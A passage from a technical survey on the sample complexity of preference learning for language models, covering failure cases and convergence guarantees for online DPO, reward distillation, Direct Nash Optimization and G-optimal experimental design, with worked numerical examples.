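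Pessimism helps most when the data cover the target well and other policies badly. In the two-response example from the previous section, the data cover the target badly. Density-ratio coverage is 900 and all-policy coverage is 1,000, so using the first instead of the second barely improves the guarantee. A pessimistic learner would also be slow to favour the good response, because that response has the least data. The learner needs more labels on it, and an on-policy method can collect them only if its own policy starts to produce that response.

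## A two-response problem in which on-policy DPO fails

On-policy training can run for a very long time before the policy samples a good response that the reference policy rarely produces. Xie and colleagues prove this in their 2024 paper using a problem with one prompt and two responses. The better response has reward 1 and the worse one has reward 1/2, so the labeller prefers the better response 62% of the time.

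The reference policy generates the better response with probability $p = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$ and the worse one otherwise. The policy class contains only the reference policy and the target, so realizability holds and the learner only has to identify which one is the target. At β = 0.05, p is about 0.08, while the target generates the better response 99.95% of the time.

### The proof

Online DPO starts at the reference policy and draws one pair per round. The proof follows what happens while it draws nothing but duplicates:

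1. Both responses in the first pair are the worse one with probability $(1-p)^2$, which is at least $1-2p$.
2. An identical pair has a loss of $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2$ under either policy, so both policies fit the data equally well.
3. The learner keeps the reference policy, and the next pair comes from the same distribution as the first.
4. The chance that T rounds in a row go this way is at least $(1-2p)^T$. This is at least 1/4 as long as T is no more than $1/(2p) = \tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$.

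The reference policy does much worse than the target on the KL-regularised objective. A policy that always produces the better response would gain $(1-p)/2$ in reward over the reference policy. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log(1/p) = 1/(8\beta)$, so the penalty is $1/8$ for every $\beta$. The target does at least as well as this policy.

Proposition 2.1 in the paper gives the full result. For any β below (log 2)/8, or about 0.087, there is a reference policy such that, for every $T \le \tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$, with constant probability (1/4 in the proof), all T + 1 policies that online DPO produces fall short of the target by at least 1/8 in KL-regularised reward. The 1/8 bound is conservative, since the shortfall in this problem is above 1/4 for every permitted β and approaches 3/8 as β shrinks.

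The limit on T is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, about 260 at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. A learner that runs for that many rounds has a 36% or 37% chance of having seen only duplicates.

Almost all of the difficulty is in waiting for a pair that contains both responses. If the labeller picks the better response in the first such pair, the target policy has the lower loss and the learner switches to it at once. Otherwise, the learner stays at the reference policy and must wait for more such pairs.

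### Breaking the tie

Step 3 relies on the convention that the learner breaks ties in favour of the reference policy. When every pair is a duplicate, the target and the reference policy minimise the DPO loss equally well, so a learner that broke the tie the other way would reach the target by luck after one round.

The convention is reasonable because it matches gradient descent. The gradient of the loss on an identical pair is zero, so a model that starts at the reference policy stays there. A rule that favoured the rare response would not be safe, because if that response had reward 0 instead of 1, the learner would receive the same duplicates and the rule would lead it to the wrong answer.

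A better rule would break ties towards a policy that tries both responses, since the next few pairs could then settle the question. Online DPO lacks this kind of deliberate exploration, which the paper's own algorithm, XPO, adds through a bonus in the loss. Exploration would take few samples here, because coverability is at most 2 and, at β = 0.05, a pair with one response from the target policy and one from the reference policy would be informative 92% of the time.

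### Why fresh samples do not help

On-policy training is meant to improve the data by improving the policy, but in this problem the policy cannot improve until it samples an informative pair. Until then, it remains identical to the reference policy, so each new pair is no more useful than one from an offline dataset.

The same proof therefore covers offline DPO, and Xie and colleagues note that it also covers iterative DPO. Drawing pairs in large batches reduces the number of rounds, but not the number of comparisons needed to find the better response. Xie and colleagues distinguish this problem from the better-known weakness of offline DPO, its lack of on-policy samples. Here the learner has on-policy samples but still fails because the reference policy covers the target badly.

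In the two-response problem, the learner has no indirect way to reach the better response. A language model may be able to reach it by generalising from comparisons of other responses that share some of its features. The proposition shows what can happen without such generalisation, but it can't be used to determine how much a real model generalises.

### The scale of the reward

β matters only in relation to differences in reward, and the gap of 1/2 in this problem is small. The argument about duplicates never uses the labels, so it works for a gap of any size Δ. If the reference policy writes the better response with probability $e^{-\Delta/(4\beta)}$, online DPO can remain at least Δ/4 short of the target for $\tfrac12 e^{\Delta/(4\beta)}$ rounds. These are the values at β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments:

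| Reward gap Δ | How often the better response wins | Its probability under the reference policy | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.08 | 6 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.007 | 74 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.0006 | 900 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.000004 | 134,000 |

At this β, the proposition does not apply to a gap of 1/2, but for a gap of 5 it rules out learning on any ordinary budget for human labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap Δ is the logarithm of the odds that the better response wins, so it can be measured. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that near-certain preferences are common in practice, which implies a very large reward range. If the better response wins 99.9% of the time, the gap is 6.9 and the value in the last column would be about 16 million.

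The wait for the first informative pair depends only on how often the reference policy generates the rare response, so a small β does not make that response harder to find. β does determine how rare a response can be while the target policy still makes it likely. When the reference probability is far below $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$, the KL penalty outweighs the reward, so the target rarely generates the response either, and missing it makes almost no difference.

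These counts are for a single prompt. For the experiments in the paper's preprint, Xie and colleagues built each preference pair from only two responses per prompt. If prompts had nothing in common, even a wait of 74 pairs would be far too long at that rate, so practical training depends heavily on what the model carries over from one prompt to another.

### The general bound

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, state the result in a more general form. For a fixed feature dimension and a fixed target accuracy, the number of labelled samples that online DPO needs in the worst case is at least of order

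$$\min\left\{C_{\text{ratio}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}),\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}.$$

In the two-response problem, density-ratio coverage is about 1/p, and the proposition's limit on T is half of that. The second term is the upper bound on coverage implied by the target's closed form, so the T that online DPO needs may grow in proportion to coverage, up to the largest value that β and the reward range allow. When $R_{\max}$ is smaller than β, this bound is below about 2.7, and Foster and colleagues note that online DPO is then efficient.

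In their version of online DPO, the learner receives a numerical reward for each response instead of a comparison between two. This more detailed feedback does not shorten the wait, because the learner gets no feedback on a response it never draws.

The bound applies to both on-policy and offline learners. As Kim and colleagues point out, it therefore can't explain why on-policy training does better once learning has started.

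### More than two responses

The published version of the paper includes a variant meant to answer the objection that the reference policy in this problem is unusually lopsided. The variant fixes the reference policy first, then chooses the rewards to make online DPO fail. There are K responses, with K between 4 and $e^{1/(8\beta)}$. The response that the reference policy is least likely to produce has reward 1, and the others have reward 0. With constant probability, online DPO makes no progress for K/2 rounds. At β = 0.02, K can be as large as 518.

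In this variant, most pairs can contain two different responses and still not help the learner identify the right policy. The responses are equally good, so the target and the reference policy both predict that each will win half the time. The loss is again log 2 under either policy, so diverse samples are useful only if they include the response that distinguishes the two policies.

Xie and colleagues state this variant for an arbitrary reference policy, which is too broad. They calculate the shortfall using the probabilities of a uniform reference policy. If the reference policy gives the best response zero probability, the KL penalty for producing that response is infinite, so the target also gives it zero probability and missing it causes no shortfall. The argument still works when the reference policy gives that response a probability of at least $e^{-7/(8\beta)}$, which is about one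 in 40 million at β = 0.05.

### When the policy becomes too concentrated

Good initial coverage does not guarantee that informative pairs will keep appearing, because the policy that generates the data changes. Suppose the two responses again have rewards 1 and 1/2 and β is 0.05, but the reference policy now assigns each one probability 1/2. Density-ratio coverage is then below 2. Let the policy class be linear softmax with one feature, equal to 1 for the better response and 0 for the worse one. Let the log-ratio radius R be 10, the smallest value for which the class includes the target.

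Half of all pairs are informative at the start, so online DPO soon draws one. The labeller has a 38% chance of picking the worse response. If that happens, and this is the only label to fit, the DPO loss is lowest at the edge of the policy class, where the better response has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Only about one pair in 11,000 is then informative.

The duplicates between informative pairs do not change the policy, so it stays about 0.5 short of the target, which is the whole reward gap. A single label in favour of the better response would bring the policy back to an even split, but the average wait for another informative pair is about $\tfrac12 e^{1/(2\beta)}$ rounds. This wait is exponential in 1/β even though the reference policy covers both responses well.

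Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can lead to "degenerate behavior", in which the algorithm explores too little at small β even when the reference policy has good coverage. They say this can be shown, but they give no theorem or proof. The example above confirms that this behavior can occur in a learner that refits completely after every label. Language-model training takes small gradient steps on batches of pairs, so one unlucky label would do much less damage there.

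Xie and colleagues solve this by drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, which makes the method online but no longer on-policy. In the example, half the pairs would then be informative however concentrated the current policy became. After 100 pairs, the learner would have about 50 informative labels, with about a 95% chance that most of them favour the better response. In their experiments, however, they drew both responses from the current policy, with β = 0.1.

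A larger first batch would also prevent the failure in this example while keeping the method on-policy. A hundred pairs from the reference policy would supply the same 50 or so useful labels before the first update, and so before the policy could concentrate on the wrong response.

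## On-policy DPO whose coverage improves from round to round

A large enough first batch moves the policy closer to the target, so the policy's next batch tends to contain more informative pairs. Kim and colleagues (ICML 2026) call this the coverage improvement principle and use it to prove that on-policy DPO can converge quickly with passive exploration alone.

### Coverage as a function of distance

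The proof follows the distance between the learned parameter vector and the target's, θ*. To translate distance into coverage, Kim and colleagues use the same local coverage function as in their offline lower bound:

$$C(r) = \max_{\|\theta-\theta^*\|\le r} C_{\text{feat}}(\pi_\theta).$$

C(0) equals 1. C(r) never falls as r grows, because a larger ball contains every policy in a smaller one. If the current policy lies within r of the target, in any direction, the next batch has a coverage coefficient of at most C(r).

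In the linear softmax class, C(r) is at most $e^{2r}$, because feature coverage never exceeds density-ratio coverage and a move of distance r changes log-probabilities by at most 2r. The bound is about 22,000 at distance 5, 148 at distance 2.5 and 1.5 at distance 0.2, so halving a long distance lowers it far more than halving a short one. C(r) can be much smaller, and for some feature maps it may grow only polynomially.

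### What the analysis assumes

The analysis keeps the Bradley-Terry model and realizability from the standard setup, with θ* inside the ball of radius R. It also assumes exact labels and places one condition on the target and another on the shape of C(r).

The target's own responses must vary in every feature direction. Formally, $V(\pi^*) \succeq \lambda I$ for some λ > 0, where I is the identity matrix. Because feature vectors have length at most 1, their total variance is at most 1, so λ cannot exceed 1/d, and it can be far smaller. With two responses and one feature, a target that picks the better response 90% of the time has λ = 0.09, while one that picks it 99.95% of the time has λ = 0.0005.

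This assumption accounts for a failure that feature coverage misses. In the previous section's example of an unlucky first label, the reference policy split its probability evenly, but one wrong label sent the learned policy to the opposite extreme from the target. The learned policy and the target are equally concentrated, so their feature covariances are equal and feature coverage is a perfect 1, yet only one pair in 11,000 is informative. λ reflects this scarcity. It is about 0.000045 in the example, and the required batch size grows in proportion to 1/λ. When rewards are fixed and β shrinks, the target concentrates and λ can fall exponentially in 1/β, even if the reference policy covers the target well.

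The theorem requires the square root of C(r) to be convex, or to have a slightly weaker property. Without this condition, the error could start to fall and then stall at an intermediate distance where coverage was unexpectedly bad. The condition is mild because the proof also works with any upper bound on C(r) that meets it and equals 1 at distance zero, and $e^{2r}$ always qualifies. Using $e^{2r}$ may greatly increase the batch size the theorem requires.

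Labels are exact when the labeller prefers each response with precisely the Bradley-Terry probability. If a language model labels the pairs, the learner converges to that model's preferences, even where they differ from people's.

If the labeller does not follow the Bradley-Terry model, there may be no single target to approach. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss still has a unique best policy for each combination of preferences, reference policy and sampling policy. But that best policy can change when the sampling policy does. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. A uniform sampler leads DPO to give all three equal rewards. A sampler that rarely samples C leads it to rank A above B, and one that rarely samples A leads it to rank B above C. An on-policy learner changes its sampler every round, so the best policy could change during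 training.

### One round of training

Proposition 3.1 in the paper bounds the error after one round. Suppose the current policy lies within distance $r_k$ of the target. The learner draws n pairs from it, collects labels and minimises the DPO loss on that batch. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy lies within $r_{k+1}$ of the target, where, for Euclidean distance,

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}, \qquad A = \frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d}{\lambda\beta^2}\,\log\frac{9\beta R n}{\delta}.$$

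The bound holds only if the resulting $r_{k+1}$ is at most R and at most 1/(2β). The proof turns a good fit to the labels into a small parameter error:

1. The new policy minimises the DPO loss, so it explains the batch's labels at least as well as the target does.
2. A good fit to the batch implies accurate predictions on new pairs from the same sampler. The proof lays a fine grid over the parameter ball and shows that, with high probability, no grid point with poor predictions could have fitted the batch this well. The squared error in the predicted chance of winning, averaged over pairs from the current policy, is then at most $(4d/n)\log(9\beta Rn/\delta)$.
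3. The learner needs reward gaps, and the chance of winning barely changes with the gap once the gap is large. Converting the squared error in probabilities into a squared error in reward gaps multiplies it by up to about $26\,e^{4\beta R}$.
4. For one pair, the error in the reward gap is $\beta(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top(\phi_1-\phi_2)$. Its average square over pairs from the current policy $\pi_k$ is $2\beta^2(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top V(\pi_k)(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$, which measures the parameter error by the sampler's own covariance.
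5. Feature coverage transfers this to the target. Since $V(\pi^*) \preceq C(r_k)\,V(\pi_k)$, the same parameter error measured by the target's covariance is at most $C(r_k)$ times as large.
6. The target's covariance is at least λ in every direction, so dividing by λ gives a bound on the ordinary squared distance.

Coverage appears only in step 5. An error in a direction the current policy rarely explores adds little to the loss, but $C(r_k)$ limits how much that error matters under the target.

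The limit of 1/(2β) comes from step 3. A fitted policy might predict a larger reward gap than any real one, and the win probability is even less sensitive to gaps that large, so the first bound on the error contains an extra factor. The proof uses that bound to restrict how extreme the predictions can be, obtains a tighter bound and repeats. The extra factor disappears in the limit of infinitely many repetitions if $r_{k+1}$ is small enough.

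### Repeating the round

The starting error is at most R. Each round's bound then supplies the distance for the next, and the whole argument reduces to the recursion

$$r_0 = R, \qquad r_{k+1} = \sqrt{\frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}}.$$

For a fixed factor ρ below 1, one round multiplies the error bound r by ρ or less wherever the right-hand side is below ρr. Because $\sqrt{C(r)}$ is convex, the values of r that satisfy this condition form a single interval. If R is in that interval, the bound keeps shrinking until it reaches the interval's lower end, which is at most $(e/\rho)\sqrt{A/n}$.

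Theorem 3.2 states the result after K rounds. If n is at least a constant times $A\,C(R)/\rho^2$, with a factor of K added inside the logarithm in A, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_K\,\|\,\pi^*) \;\le\; \|\hat\theta_K-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \max\left\{\frac{e^2A}{\rho^2 n},\; R^2\rho^{2K}\right\}.$$

The theorem also requires R and $\sqrt{C(R)}$ to be at least of order 1/β. The second term falls exponentially in the number of rounds. The first term is the floor, and it doesn't contain C(R) because coverage is close to 1 by the time the error is small.

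A numerical example shows how the recursion behaves. Take $C(r) = e^{2r}$ and R = 5, and set A to 1, which ignores every constant and logarithm. The recursion becomes $r_{k+1} = e^{r_k}/\sqrt n$. These are the error bounds for three batch sizes at β = 0.1:

| Round | n = 500 | n = 900 | n = 3,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | No guarantee | 4.95 | 2.47 |
| 2 | – | 4.69 | 0.20 |
| 3 | – | 3.64 | 0.020 |
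| 4 | – | 1.27 | 0.017 |
| 5 | – | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| 6 | – | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| 7 | – | 0.035 | 0.017 |

With batches of 3,600 comparisons, the first round only halves the error, but this cuts the coverage bound from 22,000 to about 140, so the second round can reduce the error by a factor of 12. After four rounds, or 14,400 comparisons, the error is about 0.017, and more rounds of the same size barely reduce it. A learner that kept sampling from the reference policy would have an error of $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$ and would need about 76 million comparisons to reach 0.017.

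### A batch that is too small

With batches of 500, the formula bounds the distance after one round at 6.6. This is more than the starting distance of 5, so the bound guarantees no progress and the recursion cannot begin. From this starting distance, the bound improves only when the batch size $n$ is above $e^{10}/25$, or about 881.

Because the threshold is sharp, a slightly better reference policy can make the difference between a guarantee of fast convergence and no guarantee. If the target were at distance 4.6 instead of 5, batches of 500 would be enough, and the bound would fall to about 0.05 in six rounds.

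β also affects the threshold through the limit on $r_{k+1}$. At β = 0.1 the limit is 5, the same as R, so it changes nothing. At β = 0.2 it is 2.5, and the first batch needs at least 3,524 comparisons. The run with 3,600 still qualifies, but the one with 900 does not.

The proposition is only an upper bound, so training may still succeed when the guarantee fails. But a small batch can leave the learner worse off than before, because the fit can land anywhere in the ball of radius R. It may end up as far as 2R from the target, where the coverage bound is $e^{4R}$, or about 485 million for R = 5. Xie and colleagues' two-response problem confirms that the dependence on initial coverage is real in the worst case.

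In the recursion, the policy's own samples become useful only when the policy is close enough to the target. One way around this is to begin with data from other sources. Sun et al. (2026), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, propose that preference training has an early stage that benefits from diverse data and a later stage that benefits from high-quality data. This two-stage pattern would fit the recursion. They developed an algorithm to find the boundary between the stages and tested the idea on five language models.

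### What the exponential rate leaves out

The error shrinks exponentially only until it reaches the floor, which is about $1/\sqrt n$ in the example. Reaching an error of 0.001 therefore takes a final batch of about a million comparisons, and the total number of comparisons still grows as 1/ε².

Corollary 3.3 gives the total. With βR held constant, and ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of the dimension, the two approaches compare as follows:

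$$n_{\text{fixed sampler}} \gtrsim \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

With on-policy sampling, coverage no longer multiplies the number of comparisons needed to reach a given precision. In the example, a fixed sampler needs about 22 billion comparisons to reach an error of 0.001.

The paper's introduction gives the on-policy total as C(R) log(1/ε), omitting the R²/ε² term. This is accurate only when the error ε is above roughly $R/\sqrt{C(R)}$, or 0.034 in the example. Below that, Kim and colleagues' "exponential separation in overhead" becomes a saving by a factor of about $C(R)/R^2$, which no longer grows as ε shrinks.

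The total number of comparisons still includes C(R), because the first batch comes from the reference policy. If C(R) is a trillion, on-policy DPO needs on the order of a trillion comparisons before the theorem's guarantee applies.

Part of the error floor arises because the algorithm discards the data it collected in earlier rounds. Keeping the later batches, which have almost the same coverage, should lower the error further. The proof does not apply directly to that version because it assumes that all pairs in a batch are drawn independently from one policy.

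Corollary 3.3 also treats the factor $e^{4\beta R}$ as a constant. Since the largest possible reward gap is 2βR, this amounts to assuming that rewards have a bounded range. Kim and colleagues defend this by noting that practitioners usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If R is large enough to make βR large, the guarantee still improves on the fixed sampler's worst case when β is below 1/4, but only for target errors well below $e^{-2\beta R}$, which is about 0.14 at βR = 1 and about 0.00005 at βR = 5.

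### The batch size with its constants restored

The example set A to 1. For ten features (d = 10) with the largest possible λ, 0.1, and with β = 0.2 and R = 5, the part of A before the logarithm is

$$\frac{52 \times e^{4}\times 10}{0.1\times 0.2^2} \approx 7.1\text{ million}.$$

At δ = 0.05 the logarithm is about 33, so A is about 230 million. One guaranteed round from the reference policy then takes about 820 billion comparisons, compared with 3,524 in the simplified example. Even a sampler with perfect coverage would need about 25 million.

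*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model over six rounds, with about 100,000 prompts per round, and GPT-4's labels alone cost about $34,000 per round. The guarantee for ten features requires about eight million times as many comparisons as that experiment had prompts per round.

The number is large because the proof multiplies several worst cases. It assumes that every reward gap is as hard to learn from as the largest, that the error lies in the direction where the target varies least, and that coverage is as bad as it could be at that distance. Real training is unlikely to meet all three conditions at once. The theorem is better evidence about how the number of comparisons needed depends on coverage than about how many to collect in practice.

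The constants also matter for the comparison with a fixed sampler. If the fixed sampler's rate had a constant of 1, it would be lower than the on-policy guarantee for every ε at R = 5, because A is far larger than $e^{10}$. With βR fixed at 1 and the same d and λ, $C(R) = e^{2R}$ exceeds A only for R above about 10. The proof therefore establishes an advantage when coverage is very poor but does not settle moderate cases.

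That comparison is also limited because the lower bound for fixed samplers uses almost uniform targets, for which λ is about 1/d. For a more decisive target, λ can be tiny, and the on-policy guarantee gets weaker even if C(R) stays the same.

### Fewer comparisons in the middle rounds

Equal batches are wasteful because the rounds differ in difficulty. Multiplying the error by ρ takes about $C(r)/(\rho^2r^2)$ comparisons when A is 1. For $C(r) = e^{2r}$ and ρ = ½, this requirement falls and then rises again:

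| Error before the round | Bound on coverage | Comparisons needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22,000 | 3,524 |
| 2.5 | 148 | 95 |
| 1.25 | 12 | 31 |
| 0.63 | 3.5 | 36 |
| 0.31 | 1.9 | 77 |
| 0.16 | 1.4 | 224 |
| 0.08 | 1.2 | 766 |

Poor coverage makes the first round expensive. In the last rows coverage is nearly perfect, but telling two close policies apart takes many labels.

Corollary 3.6 uses this pattern to save comparisons. The learner starts with a batch large enough for the initial coverage, shrinks the batches geometrically while the error is large, and finishes with one large batch for precision. The corollary requires C(r) to grow faster than r² by some fixed power once r is large enough. Under that condition, the small batches total at most a constant times the first batch. The number of rounds grows like log R and no longer depends on ε.

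In the example, the first six rows of the table use about 4,000 comparisons in total and reduce the error to 0.08. A final batch of about 4,000 reduces it to 0.017. This schedule uses about 8,000 comparisons over seven rounds, compared with 14,400 over four rounds with equal batches.

Kim and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more data early, when coverage is bad, and late, when practitioners want precision. The exact schedule would be difficult to follow because it depends on C(r) and on the distance to a target that the learner doesn't know. Shrinking the batches too early could also stop progress, just as a small first batch does. In practice, each extra round also requires generating new responses and waiting for new labels.

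### Fitting reward differences instead of labels

Binary labels are noisy. If the better response wins 62% of the time, a single label gives little information about how much better it is. Many projects already have a reward model that scores each response, so the learner can use the difference between two scores directly. Reward distillation does this by adjusting the policy until the gap in its implicit reward matches the gap in the reward model's scores.

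REBEL, an existing algorithm of this kind, draws pairs from the current policy and measures the new policy's log-ratios against that policy. Kim and colleagues object that this changes the reference every round. If each fit is perfect, one round multiplies the policy's probabilities by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, where $\tilde r$ is the reward model's score, and normalises them. After K rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{K\tilde r/\beta}$, which is the target for a penalty of β/K.

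In the first section's two-response example, one perfect round raises the odds of the good response from 1:999 to about 9:1, as the target requires. A second round would raise them to about 79,000:1. In the limit of many rounds, the policy produces only the highest-scoring response.

The learner can keep the original target in two simple ways. It can measure every log-ratio against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as on-policy DPO does, or it can keep the moving reference and subtract $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reward already reflected in the policy, from the scores. With a perfect fit, the two give the same result.

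Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, are more favourable to moving references. They prove that an on-policy version of REBEL finds a near-optimal policy using a number of samples and gradient steps that depends on how often the starting model produces an optimal response. The two papers disagree mainly about the goal. Huang and colleagues want the highest expected reward, which a policy achieves by always giving the best response, whereas Kim and colleagues want the KL-regularised target and would count that policy as a failure.

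The 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues also shows that on-policy training can make coverage worse. One example uses REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of sampled responses in proportion to their reward. The starting model gives the best response a probability of at least 1/6. During training, the expected reward rises steadily while the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients, and with or without a KL penalty towards the starting model.

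REINFORCE changes each response's parameter in proportion to that response's current probability, so a common response with a decent reward can gain probability faster than a less common one with the best reward and crowd it out. Kim and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the learner fully minimises the DPO loss in every round, so it doesn't rule out a similar collapse in a neural network that takes a limited number of gradient steps.

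### A faster rate and a different measure of coverage

In the linear class, exact reward differences would make the problem almost trivial, because each pair supplies one linear equation and d pairs with linearly independent feature differences determine θ*. Kim and colleagues therefore analyse distillation for general function classes, in which each function f takes values in [−R, R] and defines a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{f}$.

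The proof relies on the absence of noise, which means the fitted policy matches the reward model's score differences on every pair in the batch if the class can represent the reward model. A standard result from learning theory then implies that the two disagree on only a small fraction of new pairs from the same sampler, roughly D/n, where D measures the complexity of the class.

To benefit from this, the analysis has to measure errors by their average size instead of their average square. Suppose the fitted function is exactly right on 99.9% of pairs and wrong by 2 on the rest. The average error is 0.002, but the root-mean-square error is 0.063. With a disagreement rate of 1/n, the average error is of order 1/n, while the root-mean-square error falls only as $1/\sqrt n$.

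Coverage has to use the same measure. The mean absolute deviation of a function f under a policy π is

$$\mathrm{MAD}_\pi(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\big|f(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[f(x,y')]\big|\Big].$$

Deviation-based coverage is the smallest factor C for which $\mathrm{MAD}_{\pi^*}(f) \le C\cdot\mathrm{MAD}_\mu(f)$ for every difference f between two functions in the class. Its local version, $C_{\text{MAD}}(r)$, takes the worst case over policies whose functions have a mean absolute deviation of at most r from the target's. This again leads to a recursion, now with $r_{k+1}$ proportional to $C_{\text{MAD}}(r_k)/n$ and no square root. Theorem 5.1 gives the error after K rounds, up to constants, as

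$$\mathrm{MAD}_{\pi^*}(\hat f_K - f^*) \;\lesssim\; \max\left\{\frac{R\,D\log(Kn/\delta)}{\rho\, n},\; R\rho^K,\; \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\right\}.$$

The floor now falls as 1/n, so halving it requires doubling the batch size instead of quadrupling it. The last term is the reward model's error, which distillation cannot remove. On-policy DPO has a similar problem if its labeller is wrong.

Distillation still depends on the initial coverage, since the batch size must be at least of order $D\,C_{\text{MAD}}(R)$. But each comparison costs much less, because it comes from a reward model instead of a person.

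The theorem also needs $C_{\text{MAD}}$ to have a convex upper bound that stays moderate near zero. In the linear class, $e^{4r/\lambda}$ is such a bound. For a general class the assumption can fail, because two functions may agree almost everywhere under the target but differ enormously on a few responses. Their average difference is then small, even though the sampler gives those few responses far too little probability. Kim and colleagues point out that smoothness rules this out, because a smooth function cannot be very large at one point without also being large nearby. Whether a language model's implicit reward is smooth in the relevant sense is an open question.

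### Assuming good coverage in every round

Earlier work on batched on-policy training assumed adequate coverage in each round separately. Rosset and colleagues prove a guarantee under this assumption for Direct Nash Optimization, which drops the Bradley-Terry model to handle cyclic preferences. The method is designed to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

In each round t, the algorithm scores every response by its chance of beating a random response from the current policy. It then aims for an intermediate target, $\pi^*_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\,e^{r_t/\tau}$, where $r_t$ is that win rate and τ controls the size of the step. The theorem bounds how far the learned policy is from this intermediate target after N pairs:

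$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{t+1},\pi^*_{t+1})^2\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{C_t\,B^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

TV is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. B limits how far log-probabilities can move in one round. The coefficient $C_t$ bounds a ratio of squared errors in log-ratios. The numerator is the error on pairs with one response from the intermediate target and one from the new policy, and the denominator is the error on pairs in the training data. Formally, this ratio must stay below $C_t$ for every policy the algorithm might produce.

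This coefficient is easier to control than coverage of the final target. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the intermediate target gives no response more than $e^{1/\tau}$ times its current probability. With τ = 1 the ratio is at most about 2.7, however far the final policy is from the current one. Rosset and colleagues therefore argue for drawing both responses from the current policy or one close to it.

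But the theorem applies to a single round and does not show that $C_{t+1}$ will be smaller than $C_t$. Kim and colleagues connect the rounds by deriving the next round's coverage from the current round's error. For convergence over many rounds, Rosset and colleagues rely on an earlier result for exact updates and expect each round's error to add to it.

Progress can also be slow when the good response is rare, even if $C_t$ is small. In the two-response example from the first section, the good response has probability 0.001 and wins 73% of its comparisons with the bad one. With τ = 1, the intermediate target raises its probability to about 0.00126, and it would take about 30 exact updates to reach one half.

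A policy that made no update would miss the intermediate target by only 0.00026 in total variation, and its coefficient $C_t$ would be about 1.1. The bound rules out that policy only if it is smaller than the square of 0.00026, which takes about 15 million pairs in a single round with the other factors set to 1. Poor initial coverage therefore raises the accuracy that each round must achieve instead of raising the coefficient.

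## Choosing in advance which responses to compare

Poor initial coverage hurts on-policy DPO because its first batch comes from the reference policy. A learner that can request a label on any pair of responses can instead work out beforehand which comparisons would reveal most about the reward, and include responses that the reference policy almost never generates. Kim and colleagues use this idea in a version of DPO that needs only two rounds and has a guarantee with no coverage term.

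### G-optimal design

The method comes from experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing measurements. Suppose each possible measurement has a vector ψ of d features, and its expected result is $\theta^\top\psi$ for some unknown θ. An experimenter picks a distribution μ over measurements and draws n of them. The variance of the prediction for a measurement with features ψ is then proportional to

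$$\frac{\psi^\top M(\mu)^{-1}\psi}{n}, \qquad M(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\psi\psi^\top\big].$$

Call the numerator the uncertainty of that measurement. A G-optimal design is the distribution that minimises the largest uncertainty over all possible measurements. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this minimum is exactly d, provided the features span all d dimensions. It doesn't depend on the number of possible measurements, so with ten features, a million possible measurements are no harder to cover than twenty.

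The largest uncertainty can't be below d, because the average uncertainty under μ is always d. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Jamieson (2026) proves a more general version of the theorem with an argument that also shows why d is achievable. The argument takes the μ that maximises the logarithm of the determinant of M(μ). As μ puts more weight on a measurement, this quantity grows at a rate equal to that measurement's uncertainty. At the maximum, shifting weight towards any one measurement cannot increase it, so no measurement's uncertainty exceeds the average, d.

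### Designs for comparisons

Comparisons measure only differences between responses, so the theorem needs an adjustment. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with one feature for including an example and one for citing a source. The plain answer has features (0, 0), the answer with an example has (1, 0) and the answer with a source has (0, 1).

If the learner could score single answers, the G-optimal design would split its measurements evenly between the example and the source. The plain answer's features are all zero, so scoring it would give no information about θ. But comparing the example with the source only shows which of them people like more, not whether they want either one.

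Kim and colleagues therefore subtract the design's average features from each response's features, and replace M with the covariance V of the features. The smallest possible value of the largest uncertainty is still d. To prove this, they add a constant feature equal to 1 and apply the original theorem in d + 1 dimensions. The theorem gives a value of d + 1, and the constant accounts for exactly 1 of it, which leaves d.

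In the example, an answer that the sampler draws with probability p has uncertainty 1/p − 1, provided that all three answers have probability above zero.

| Plain answer | With an example | With a source | Largest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 99 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | Infinite |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 3 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 2 |

The even three-way split is the centred design, and it reaches the minimum of d = 2. Sampling from a reference policy that writes the plain answer 98% of the time would require about 50 times as many comparisons to predict every answer's reward equally well.

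### The two-round algorithm

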